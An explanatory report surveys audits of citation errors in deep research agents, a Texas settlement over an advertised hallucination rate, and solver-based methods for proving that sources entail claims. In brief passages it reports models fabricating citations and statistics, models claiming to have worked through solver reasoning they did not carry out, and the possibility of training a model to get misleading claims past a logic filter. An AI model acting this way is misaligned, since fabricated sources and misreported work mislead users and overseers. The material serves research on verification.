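The audit also measured how often answers to debate questions were one-sided, meaning that they did not include statements for both sides. This was true of 55% of GPT-5's answers and 95% of Copilot's. Citation scores miss this problem because every citation in a one-sided answer may be correct. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes the same point about research agents in general, that they can cite accurately from an unrepresentative sample of the evidence.

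### Links that don't work, and links that work but don't help

Whether a link works is the easiest thing to check about a citation. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses in reports that agents had written for 100 research queries. If an address didn't work, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

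For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, 18.5% of addresses didn't work and 13.3% counted as hallucinated. For OpenAI's agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%. Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But they also count a real page as hallucinated if the archive never copied it, which pushes the rates up.

In a second test, with questions from experts in 32 fields, 5.4% of addresses failed in business and 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its highest failure rate, 17.4%, in healthcare.

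Broken web addresses are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their answers, the share of broken addresses fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocking, but most of these probably worked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

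A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) therefore checked separately whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the statement. They tested 14 models in their own agent, so the results describe the models and not the products that companies sell. Language models judged topic and support, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to adjust the support judge.

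| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |

For four of these six models, between 46% and 61% of statements lacked support from the cited page. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages would reasonably miss this and conclude that the report is well sourced. Newer versions weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors.

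Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. It is also strict about placement, because it applies a single citation at the end of a paragraph to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the model may not have meant the citation to cover. The test set has 130 queries, but the share of queries for which each model produced a cited report (83.3% or 96.7%, for example) fits 30 queries per model better than 130.

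When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all links still worked and stayed on topic. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Claude's decline is less certain, because its percentages at most of the settings would fit samples of only 40 to 50 citations. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when combining many pages, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Longer searches may also lead a model to make more specific statements, which are harder to support.

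### Which part of an agent introduces the error

Audits of finished reports can't show where an error came from. Deep research agents usually consist of several smaller agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source systems that held the top three places on a public leaderboard for such systems in May 2026.

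They start with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation and lacks adequate support. A judge model then compares it with everything the orchestrator received and checks for four errors in order:

1. The input doesn't fully support the sentence, so the orchestrator hallucinated.
2. The input supports it, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
3. The cited input supports it, but the sentence has no citation.
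4. The sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

Suppose the researcher's notes give November 1968 as the release date of "Wonderwall Music", with a citation. The orchestrator makes the third error if it copies the date without the citation, and the first if it adds that George Martin was the producer. If the orchestrator passes all four checks, the judge repeats them on the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and keeps working backward in this way until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

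| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors from the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 59% | 85% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 29% | 53% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7% | 100% | 95% |

In the first two systems, most errors were lost or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout, most were fabrications. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the underlying model's ability explains this better than the system's design, though they didn't run the same system with different models to check.

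In AI-Q, 71% of the researcher's sampled sentences had an error, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. The orchestrator still gets most of the blame, partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another reason is that the search begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first error, so an orchestrator that drops a citation is blamed even if the researcher invented the claim.

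Extracts from a single web page were by far the most reliable material in AI-Q, with errors in only 4%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator these extracts instead of the researcher's notes. Separately, they tried adding a sentence to its instructions that told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 queries, each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from 64.5% to about 70%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be chance, although using the same queries throughout probably makes the comparison more precise than those standard errors imply.

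The main tracing results come from just 20 queries, and the judge is fallible. Its labels matched people's on 76% of the 50 sentences that both labelled.

### An advertised error rate and a regulator

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are equal limits. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

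As quoted, the rate has no unit, so it could mean one error per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 statements, which is a large difference because a summary contains many statements. The rate also depends on what counts as severe. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", but this doesn't separate severe errors from minor ones. Pieces told Fierce Healthcare that it had been developing a classification of hallucinations by risk, which the industry lacked, so it presumably set its own threshold for severe errors.

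Which errors an audit counts can change its reported rate considerably. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models on orthodontic questions, reports one rate for all hallucinations and another for those its author classed as clinically consequential. Some errors could count as consequential only if the question contained a made-up element, so the second rate depends partly on how many such questions the test includes.

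Even with a clear definition, a rate this low is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a sample, but people would have had to check each sampled summary against the patient's records.

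Pieces and the Texas attorney general negotiated a settlement with no fine or admission of wrongdoing. They asked a court to approve it in late August 2024, and the attorney general announced it on 18 September. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculates it, according to *Texas attorney general obtains settlement of alleged false and misleading statements*, a summary by the law firm Quarles. Kelley Drye, another law firm, explains that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, according to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024). These duties last five years, and the state monitors compliance.

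Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told HIPAA Journal that the rate was "the sole focus" of the agreement and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement did not determine whether the rate was accurate. It also doesn't appear to set a maximum error rate, so Pieces could comply by advertising a much higher rate, if that rate was accurate and clearly explained.

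### What an audited rate covers

Advertised rates and audited ones seldom measure the same thing.

| Product and rate | Counted per | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, advertised: 0% | linked citation | no real document behind the link |
| Lexis+ AI, audited: 17% | answer | any false statement, or a source that doesn't support a key statement |
| Pieces, advertised: under 0.001% | unclear | a "severe" or "critical" hallucination |
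| OpenAI's research agent, audited: 3.5% | web address | dead, with no archived copy |
| GPT-5 Deep Research, audited: 21% | citation | source doesn't support the statement |
| GPT-5 Deep Research, audited: 12.5% | relevant statement | no listed source supports it |

Both Lexis+ AI figures could be correct, since they count different errors. How serious a rate looks also depends on whether it is given per address or per report. OpenAI's agent cited 41 addresses per query on average, so at a hallucination rate of 3.5%, its reports averaged about 1.4 hallucinated addresses each. If these errors were independent, about three quarters of reports would contain at least one. Gemini's agent cited 113 addresses per query, so at a rate of 13.3%, its reports averaged about 15 hallucinated addresses each.

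An audit can establish an error rate for one version of a product, on one date, for questions like those in the sample. Westlaw's 33% error rate, measured on 202 questions, has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 40%, which doesn't account for graders' mistakes. By the time Magesh and colleagues published their paper, LexisNexis had replaced the version of Lexis+ AI they tested.

The audited rate can't guarantee future output, because a company may change the model, the search index or the instructions at any time, and users may start asking about something else. An audit also only measures answers, whereas a calibrated filter or a rule for abstaining withholds some of the bad ones. Publishing the audit's questions lets a developer tune the product to them.

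A company could get closer to a guarantee by checking a random sample of real queries for every new version, and withdrawing any version whose upper limit on the error rate was too high. The main obstacle is the time checking takes. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that as reports become easy to produce, tracing each claim to its evidence becomes the bottleneck, and they propose measuring the effort an audit takes alongside its results. A GPT-5 Deep Research report has about 200 citations on average. At a minute per citation, one person would need more than three hours to check one report and about 1,000 hours to check a sample of 300.

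## Machine-checked proof that a source entails a claim

Checking every citation in a long report can take a person hours, and automated judges make mistakes. For some claims, a program can instead prove that the source entails the claim, and a second program can check the proof, so nobody has to estimate how often a judge gets the logic wrong. But a language model usually has to translate the source and the claim into formulas first, and if it mistranslates either one, a valid proof may not show that the source entails the claim.

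### Proving that Harrison was 25

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), a study of contracts, uses the standard logical definition of entailment. S is the formula for the source, c is the formula for the claim, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

- The source entails the claim if S ∧ ¬c is impossible.
- The source contradicts the claim if S ∧ c is impossible.
- In every other case the claim is neutral.

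An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of formulas and either finds values that make them all true or proves that no such values exist. If it can do neither, it returns "unknown".

For the Harrison passage, we can write each date as an eight-digit number, so that 25 February 1943 is 19430225 and later dates are larger. With b for his date of birth and r for the release date, the passage becomes

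b = 19430225

19681101 ≤ r ≤ 19681130

Adding 25 years to a date adds 250,000 to its number. Harrison was 25 from his 25th birthday until the day before his 26th, so the claim about his age becomes

b + 250000 ≤ r < b + 260000

or 19680225 ≤ r < 19690225. The solver receives the formulas for the passage together with the opposite of the claim:

r < 19680225 or r ≥ 19690225

No date in November 1968 meets either condition, so the source cannot be true while the claim is false. That is the proof.

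For the George Martin claim, let produced(x) mean that x produced the album. The passage gives no formula about producers, so the solver finds one case where the passage is true and produced(Martin) is false, and another where both are true. The claim is therefore neutral, and a system that shows only proved claims deletes it.

A second source stating that Harrison produced the album isn't enough for the solver to refute the claim that Martin did, because the two could have produced it together. The solver also needs formulas stating that the album had only one producer and that Harrison and Martin are different people, which readers assume without noticing.

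Contradictory sources cause a worse problem. Suppose one source gives 1943 as Harrison's year of birth and another misprints the year. No values satisfy both, so S ∧ ¬c is impossible for every claim c, and the solver can "prove" any claim, including that George Martin produced the album. A system therefore has to check that its sources are consistent before it proves anything from them. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a solver can also identify a minimal set of statements that cannot all be true, to show the user where the conflict is.

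### Quotation

The simplest proof is a text search, which needs no formulas. If a response claims only that the source contains the words "came out in November 1968", a program can search for them, and a match proves the claim. This works on any subject and takes almost no computation.

But a match proves only that the words appear in the source. "George Martin produced the album" also appears in the sentence "It is a myth that George Martin produced the album." Kekatos and colleagues give a related example of a genuine passage quoted without the sentence that qualifies it.

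*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses quotation as one step in checking the answers of financial agents. A language model must supply an exact quotation for every number. A program discards the quotation if it isn't in the evidence or doesn't contain the number, and the system abstains if a number it needs has no support left. The model therefore can't rely on invented quotations, but it can still attach the wrong year or unit to a real one.

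Guan and colleagues had a language model classify 190 wrong answers by their earliest cause. The model attributed 76% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 17% to a wrong definition, formula or interpretation, and only two answers (1%) to an error of arithmetic or sign. No person checked these classifications, but they suggest that proving a calculation correct removes very few errors unless the system also checks where the numbers came from.

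### A valid proof of the wrong claim

The solver proves τ(S) ⊢ τ(c), a relation between two formulas. It doesn't prove that the source is true or that either formula means the same as its sentence.

Suppose a response contains the false claim that Harrison was over 30 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The correct formula is "age > 30", which the solver refutes. If the model instead writes "age < 30", the solver proves it, because Harrison was 25. The user then sees a false claim with a valid proof attached. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it passes scrutiny that a prediction alone would fail.

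The solver's output often doesn't reveal the mistake. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one formula has ">" where the other has "<". Each formula is true for some values, so the solver returns "satisfiable" for both, even though they mean different things.

A solver can tell a faithful translation from an unfaithful one if it has a trusted reference formula to compare them with. Formulas A and B are equivalent if neither A ∧ ¬B nor B ∧ ¬A can be true. A system in use has no reference formula, so Singh and colleagues trained a language model to judge a translation from the original text and the formula alone. They tested it on 950 translations of 197 problems. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it scored the faithful one higher 96% of the time, and the figure barely changed when they left out texts that also appeared in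 training. Voting among five translations achieved 86%. The solver's verdict alone achieved 50%, no better than chance, but only because every translation in the test had the same verdict as the reference.

A checker like this would catch many reversed inequalities. It is still a statistical judge, so a developer who relies on it has to measure its error rate.

### How different guarantees fail

Kekatos and colleagues classify guarantees by what the method hands to a second party who wants to check the result.

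| What the second party gets | What it establishes | What has to hold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The claim's formula follows from the evidence's | The formulas match the sentences | Valid proof of a different claim |
| Example or counterexample | At least one case breaks a rule | The formal model is complete enough | The conflict is in the model, not the evidence |
| Certificate | A property holds for every input in a stated set | The set covers what an attacker would do | The set is the wrong one |
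| Probability bound | A probability is above or below a limit | The model matches measured behaviour | Poor calibration, or simulation in place of calculation |
| Runtime verdict | One recorded run obeyed a rule | The record includes the relevant events | The failure is missing from the record |

They place conformal prediction among the probability bounds as a borderline case, since it assumes exchangeability and typically fails when the prompts change. Attribution judged by readers has no row because a second program cannot verify a reader's opinion.

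A proof and a probability bound rest on different assumptions, so a proof is not simply a stronger bound. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using proofs for the parts of a system that developers can specify exactly and statistical bounds for the rest, provided that the developer states which parts each method covers. They found no framework that combines guarantees for separate parts into one for the finished output. They also found that a system that proves its verdict scores the same on the standard fact-checking tests as one that guesses it correctly.

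### Unstated assumptions in contracts

Contracts seem well suited to proof because they consist of explicit rules. Wang and colleagues tested this on real non-disclosure agreements. One agreement lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The dataset's original labels treat this kind of clause as entailing that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

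When Wang and colleagues relabelled the examples by the logical definition, 71 changed from entailed to neutral and only 14 changed from neutral to entailed. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of labels and mostly disagreed about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. A logician settled those cases.

Five language models then judged the claims directly and also translated them into formulas for the solver Z3. The table shows false entailments as a share of all examples. A false entailment is a claim labeled neutral or contradicted that the method classified as entailed.

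| Model | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, solver | False entailments, model alone | False entailments, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 60% | 18% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65% | 48% | 26% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 42% | 31% | 14% |

The solver lowered accuracy for four of the five models. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%. But the solver cut false entailments by at least half for every model. Most of its mistakes were failures to prove something, which lose content but don't give a user a false certificate. With the weaker models, though, at least one example in eight received a valid proof of a claim that the contract doesn't entail.

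Wang and colleagues also asked the models to work through the formulas as the solver would. Claude's accuracy rose to 83%, the best result in the study. However, all the models sometimes reported conclusions that disagreed with the real solver, without having carried out the reasoning. A response that describes a proof is no evidence that one exists, so the system has to run the actual solver.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) reduces the damage from a bad translation by checking one step at a time. A language model proposes a chain of small deductions and lists what each one depends on. A solver checks each deduction, and later steps can use only those that pass. For Harrison's age, one step would derive the date of his 25th birthday, another the date of his 26th, and a third would place the release between them. If the chain gives no definite answer, the system tries to prove the claim from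 the premises and the accepted steps, then tries to prove its opposite. If both attempts fail, the answer stays "uncertain".

Natural logic doesn't use formulas. A proof turns the source sentence into the claim by replacing one phrase at a time, and labels each replacement with a logical relation. Replacing "in November 1968" with "in 1968" makes the statement less specific, so if the first version is true, the second must be too. In the system ProoFVer, the verdict depends only on the displayed sequence of labels, so readers can see exactly why the system reached it. But a learned model chooses the labels, and one wrong label can make the proof wrong.

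### Answers checked against a written policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a version of this method called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the system translates it into formal rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them.

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, except for opened software. A chatbot tells a customer whose parcel arrived 20 days ago that they can return it. The solver can't prove this, and gives the counterexample of a parcel that contains opened software. The chatbot can then ask the customer whether theirs does.

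*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which works in two stages. First, language models translate the policy into rules that people can review and correct. AWS accepts documents of up to 122,880 tokens, or roughly 100 pages. Second, when the chatbot answers a question, the system translates the answer several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent. If they differ, the answer may be ambiguous or a translation may be wrong.

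If a company will use the same policy for thousands of answers, it can justify having an expert review the rules once. This is an important advantage over translating a new source for every question. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announces a tool that writes test questions and answers from the policy, so customers can look for mistakes before they deploy it.

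AWS has changed the guarantee it advertises. The first announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), offered "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announced the general release, advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and AWS still used that figure in June 2026. The solver's own step is exact, so the remaining errors presumably come mostly from translating text into logic. The 99% is also a maximum, so a customer with a badly written handbook may get less.

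Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99% on their benchmarks, meaning the system very rarely validates a statement that the policy doesn't support. Comparing several translations should catch random errors, but not a misreading that all the translations share, which is a real risk when similar models produce them. If the handbook is out of date, the system will prove answers that follow from it but are no longer true.

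### Figures checked against company filings

Company accounts suit this method even better, because much of the translation is already done. Companies that file annual reports with the US regulator tag their figures in a format called XBRL, which records what each figure measures, its period and its unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to check answers to numerical questions.

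1. A language model answers the question. The system treats the answer as untrusted.
2. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures, periods, units and formula the calculation needs.
3. The system looks up each figure in the filing's tags. It takes the formula from the question, from the calculation rules in the filing, or from documented definitions, and never from the answer.
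4. Z3 checks whether the answer equals the result, allowing for rounding.
5. If a figure or formula is missing or ambiguous, the system abstains.

For example, Apple's operating expenses in its 2025 financial year were $34,550 million for research and development plus $27,601 million for selling and administration, or $62,151 million in total. The filing rounds to the nearest million, so the solver allows a difference of half a million, which means it accepts an answer of $62,151 million and rejects $62,152 million.

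Hall and colleagues tested the system on 600 questions, which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered. VeriFin accepted none of the 92 incorrect answers, while the methods they compared it with accepted between 6 and all 92 of them. By the binomial bound, no errors in 92 trials still leaves a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the share of incorrect answers that VeriFin would accept. (Kekatos and colleagues describe this result as none of 600 incorrect claims, which would lower the limit to 0.5%, but 600 is the number of questions.)

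Results for other models are similar. Across six answering models, VeriFin rejected all 1,375 incorrect answers on which it reached a decision. Every model answered the same 600 questions, so these aren't 1,375 independent trials. The test also favours VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the calculation rules in company filings, and VeriFin uses those same rules to find its formulas.

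On questions from two other datasets, it accepted no answers known to be wrong but abstained much more often. With Claude Haiku 4.5 answering, it abstained on about 20% of the questions from each, compared with 1% of the 600 questions. Of its 59 financial definitions, 19 were written for one of these datasets, FinanceBench, and without them it might have abstained even more on that dataset.

VeriFin also rejected 46 of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers. In one rejection that Hall and colleagues examined, the system checked a correct answer for the 2025 financial year against figures for 2026. In another, it confused the net value of property and equipment with the gross value. Both were translation errors that happened to be harmless. If the answering model had made the same mistake about the year, the two numbers would probably have matched and the wrong answer would have passed.

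FinVerify, which follows a similar pattern and adds the quotation check, accepted one incorrect answer in 596 decisions on the same benchmark. It did much worse on a set of multi-part questions for financial agents. Only 77% of the answers that passed every applicable check were correct according to the dataset's labels, compared with 56% of the answers accepted by a language-model judge.

Formal rules can also improve a model's answers without certifying them. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) puts accounting rules in the model's prompt as guidance but does not check the answer against them afterwards, so no answer comes with a proof. The system answered 94.7% of questions correctly on a financial test, about 4 percentage points more than without the rules.

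### Formulas that err on the safe side

A formula doesn't have to match its sentence exactly. Suppose the source's formula follows from the source, and the claim follows from the claim's formula. A proof between the formulas then carries over to the text:

S ⇒ τ(S) ⊢ τ(c) ⇒ c

So the formula for the source may be too weak, and the formula for the claim may be too strong, but not the other way round. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes a method for choosing formulas that err in these directions.

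Take the sentence "'Wonderwall Music' came out in the late 1960s", which has no exact translation. The method would work as follows.

1. A language model writes several candidate formulas. Suppose they give the years as 1968–69, 1967–69 and 1965–69.
2. A solver merges any that are equivalent and orders the rest by strength. Here 1968–69 is the strongest because it allows the fewest years. The result is called an entailment graph, with an arrow from each formula to every weaker one that follows from it.
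3. If the sentence is a claim that needs proof, the search starts with the strongest formula and tries to weaken it. At each step, a language model judges only the difference between two neighbouring formulas. Moving to 1967–69 adds the year 1967, which belongs to the late 1960s, so the judge accepts. Moving to 1965–69 adds 1965 and 1966. The judge rejects this because 1965 doesn't count as late, and the search stops at 1967–69.
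4. If the sentence is a source, the search starts with the weakest formula and tries to strengthen it. Moving from 1965–69 to 1967–69 is safe only if "late 1960s" rules out both 1965 and 1966. Some people would include 1966, so the judge rejects the step and the formula stays at 1965–69.
5. The gap between the two results shows what is ambiguous. Here it is 1965 and 1966, and a system could ask the user about those years.

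If u is the stronger formula and v the weaker one, the judge in step 3 decides whether the sentence holds in every case where v is true and u is false (v ∧ ¬u). In step 4, it decides whether the sentence guarantees that u is true whenever v is true (v ⇒ u).

Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formula is safe, however poor the candidates are, if the judge is sound, meaning it never accepts a step it should reject. Wrongly rejecting a step only makes the claim's formula stricter than necessary, so some claims that should have a proof don't get one. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorems. The theorems don't show that the judge understands English, and Acar and Goldweber note that no proof can establish that a formula captures a sentence.

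The tests of the method used security and deployment rules for AWS cloud services, not sources and claims. One rule requires logging for all "methods" in a certain service. Of ten candidate formulas, four allowed a configuration with no methods, while three required at least one method with logging. AWS treats a configuration with no logging as a violation, so picking the most common formula would have let violations through. The entailment graph led to the stricter formula.

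For 44 of the 64 rules, all the candidates were equivalent. The table shows the other 20, which an expert compared with the behaviour of real AWS deployments. A formula is unsafe if it allows a violation.

| Method | Unsafe | Safe and matches the expert's formula | Safe but possibly too strict | No formula chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Most common formula | 5 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
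| Language model picks the most consistent | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Same judge, one whole formula at a time | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The bottom row is the most informative because it uses the same judge without the graph, which shows that the improvement comes from giving the judge smaller questions. But with only 20 cases, finding no unsafe choices is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

In a further 152 statements, mostly altered versions of the original rules, a language model flagged 13 choices of formula as suspect, and people inspected those. In three, the judge had wrongly accepted a step and the chosen formula was unsafe. In the other ten, no candidate was strict enough. In theory, the search should then report that no safe formula exists, but the program skipped the check on its starting formulas and returned one of them anyway. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions and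 describe the method as safe in at least 149 of 152 cases. But 149 is an upper limit, because nobody inspected the unflagged choices and the flagging model was the same as the judge.

The theorem requires a sound judge, so they also measured how often the judge was right. It had accepted 30 steps in the original 20 cases. A solver could decide 23 of them from an expert's formulas, and the judge was right on 22 of those. The wrong step didn't affect the chosen formula, but one error in 23 puts the 95% upper limit on the judge's error rate at about 19%, and the theorem assumes no errors.

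### Sound claims that mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more from a sentence than logic permits, so a system can prove a claim that misleads its readers. This objection applies even if the translation is perfect.

Suppose the only established fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and a system has to check the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." In logic, A entails "A or B" for any B, so the claim has a valid proof. But most readers would conclude that other countries may face higher tariffs too, and the source gives no reason to think so.

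Statements with "if" have a similar problem. The same fact also entails "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." Readers tend to infer that lower interest rates would prevent the increase, but the tariffs will go up regardless.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, and the logic-based system checks each one against the source. The claim's score is the share of those conclusions that the system can prove. If the model lists four conclusions and the system can't prove one of them, such as that other countries may face higher tariffs, the score can't exceed 75%. Chan and colleagues suggest that the human-like reasoning habits of language models, which developers usually treat as faults, are an advantage here. They have not tested the remedy, and it loses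 the main advantage of a proof because the score depends on which conclusions the model lists.

Chan and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people who want to mislead would use plain assertions, not awkward sentences with "or". But someone could train a model to produce whatever gets past a logic-based filter. Another is that the system could show users its proof and let them decide. Many users won't read it, though, and a correct proof doesn't show them what they are wrongly inferring. A third suggestion is to require a second test in addition to logical soundness, but this would still reject reasonable inferences that aren't logically valid, such as going from "the central bank may raise rates" to "it may not".

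The examples are somewhat artificial, since few writers who knew about the French tariffs would mention other countries, but the general point is harder to dismiss. Kekatos and colleagues accept it as a real limit, and add that splitting a response into claims may change what readers infer even if every claim stays true. They argue that the objection is weaker when a claim is arithmetic, and cite VeriFin as a case where proof clearly helps. That seems right for a single figure, but a response can still mislead by its choice of figures, for instance by reporting that sales rose 10% this year without mentioning that they fell 40% the year before.

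### Which text can become formulas

Even simple-looking numerical claims leave a lot unstated. Kekatos and colleagues use the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." Before a solver can check it, someone has to decide which population, measure, dates and revision of the statistics it refers to. These choices can change the verdict. If the unemployment rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, it fell by 10%, but if the labour force also grew by 2%, the number of unemployed people fell by only about 8%. Once the scope is fixed, the proof is a short calculation. Kekatos and colleagues found no reliable method for fixing the scope, and no accepted way of stating the period that a claim like "unemployment is falling" covers.

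The kinds of text differ mainly in how much someone has to decide before the solver can start.

| Kind of text | Example | What a solver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and figures | Harrison was 25 when the album came out | Prove it from the dates, given a definition of age |
| Rules and policies | The customer can return the parcel | Prove it if the rules and the facts of the case are complete |
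| Vague description | The album sold poorly in Britain | Prove it only after someone chooses a sales threshold |
| Cause and effect | The album made Indian music popular in Britain | Confirm that a source states it, but not derive it from sales or dates |
| Evaluation | It is Harrison's most original album | Confirm only that a named critic wrote it |

A formula for a causal claim usually treats a phrase like "made popular" as a label with no meaning. If the source's formula applies the same label to the same two things, the proof succeeds, but it does little more than match words. Deriving the claim from other facts would require formal rules about what causes what, and nobody has written those rules for most subjects.

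HKU SPACE's copy of the Amazon article *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) similarly explains that automated reasoning needs precise rules, can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions that call for human judgement.

Most long texts mix all these kinds of claim. In a biography of Harrison, a system could prove his age at each release and quote the critics word for word. It would have to leave the sentences about his influence and originality unproved, delete them, or rewrite them as statements about who wrote what. If it kept only proved claims, the result would be closer to a list of dates and quotations than to a biography.
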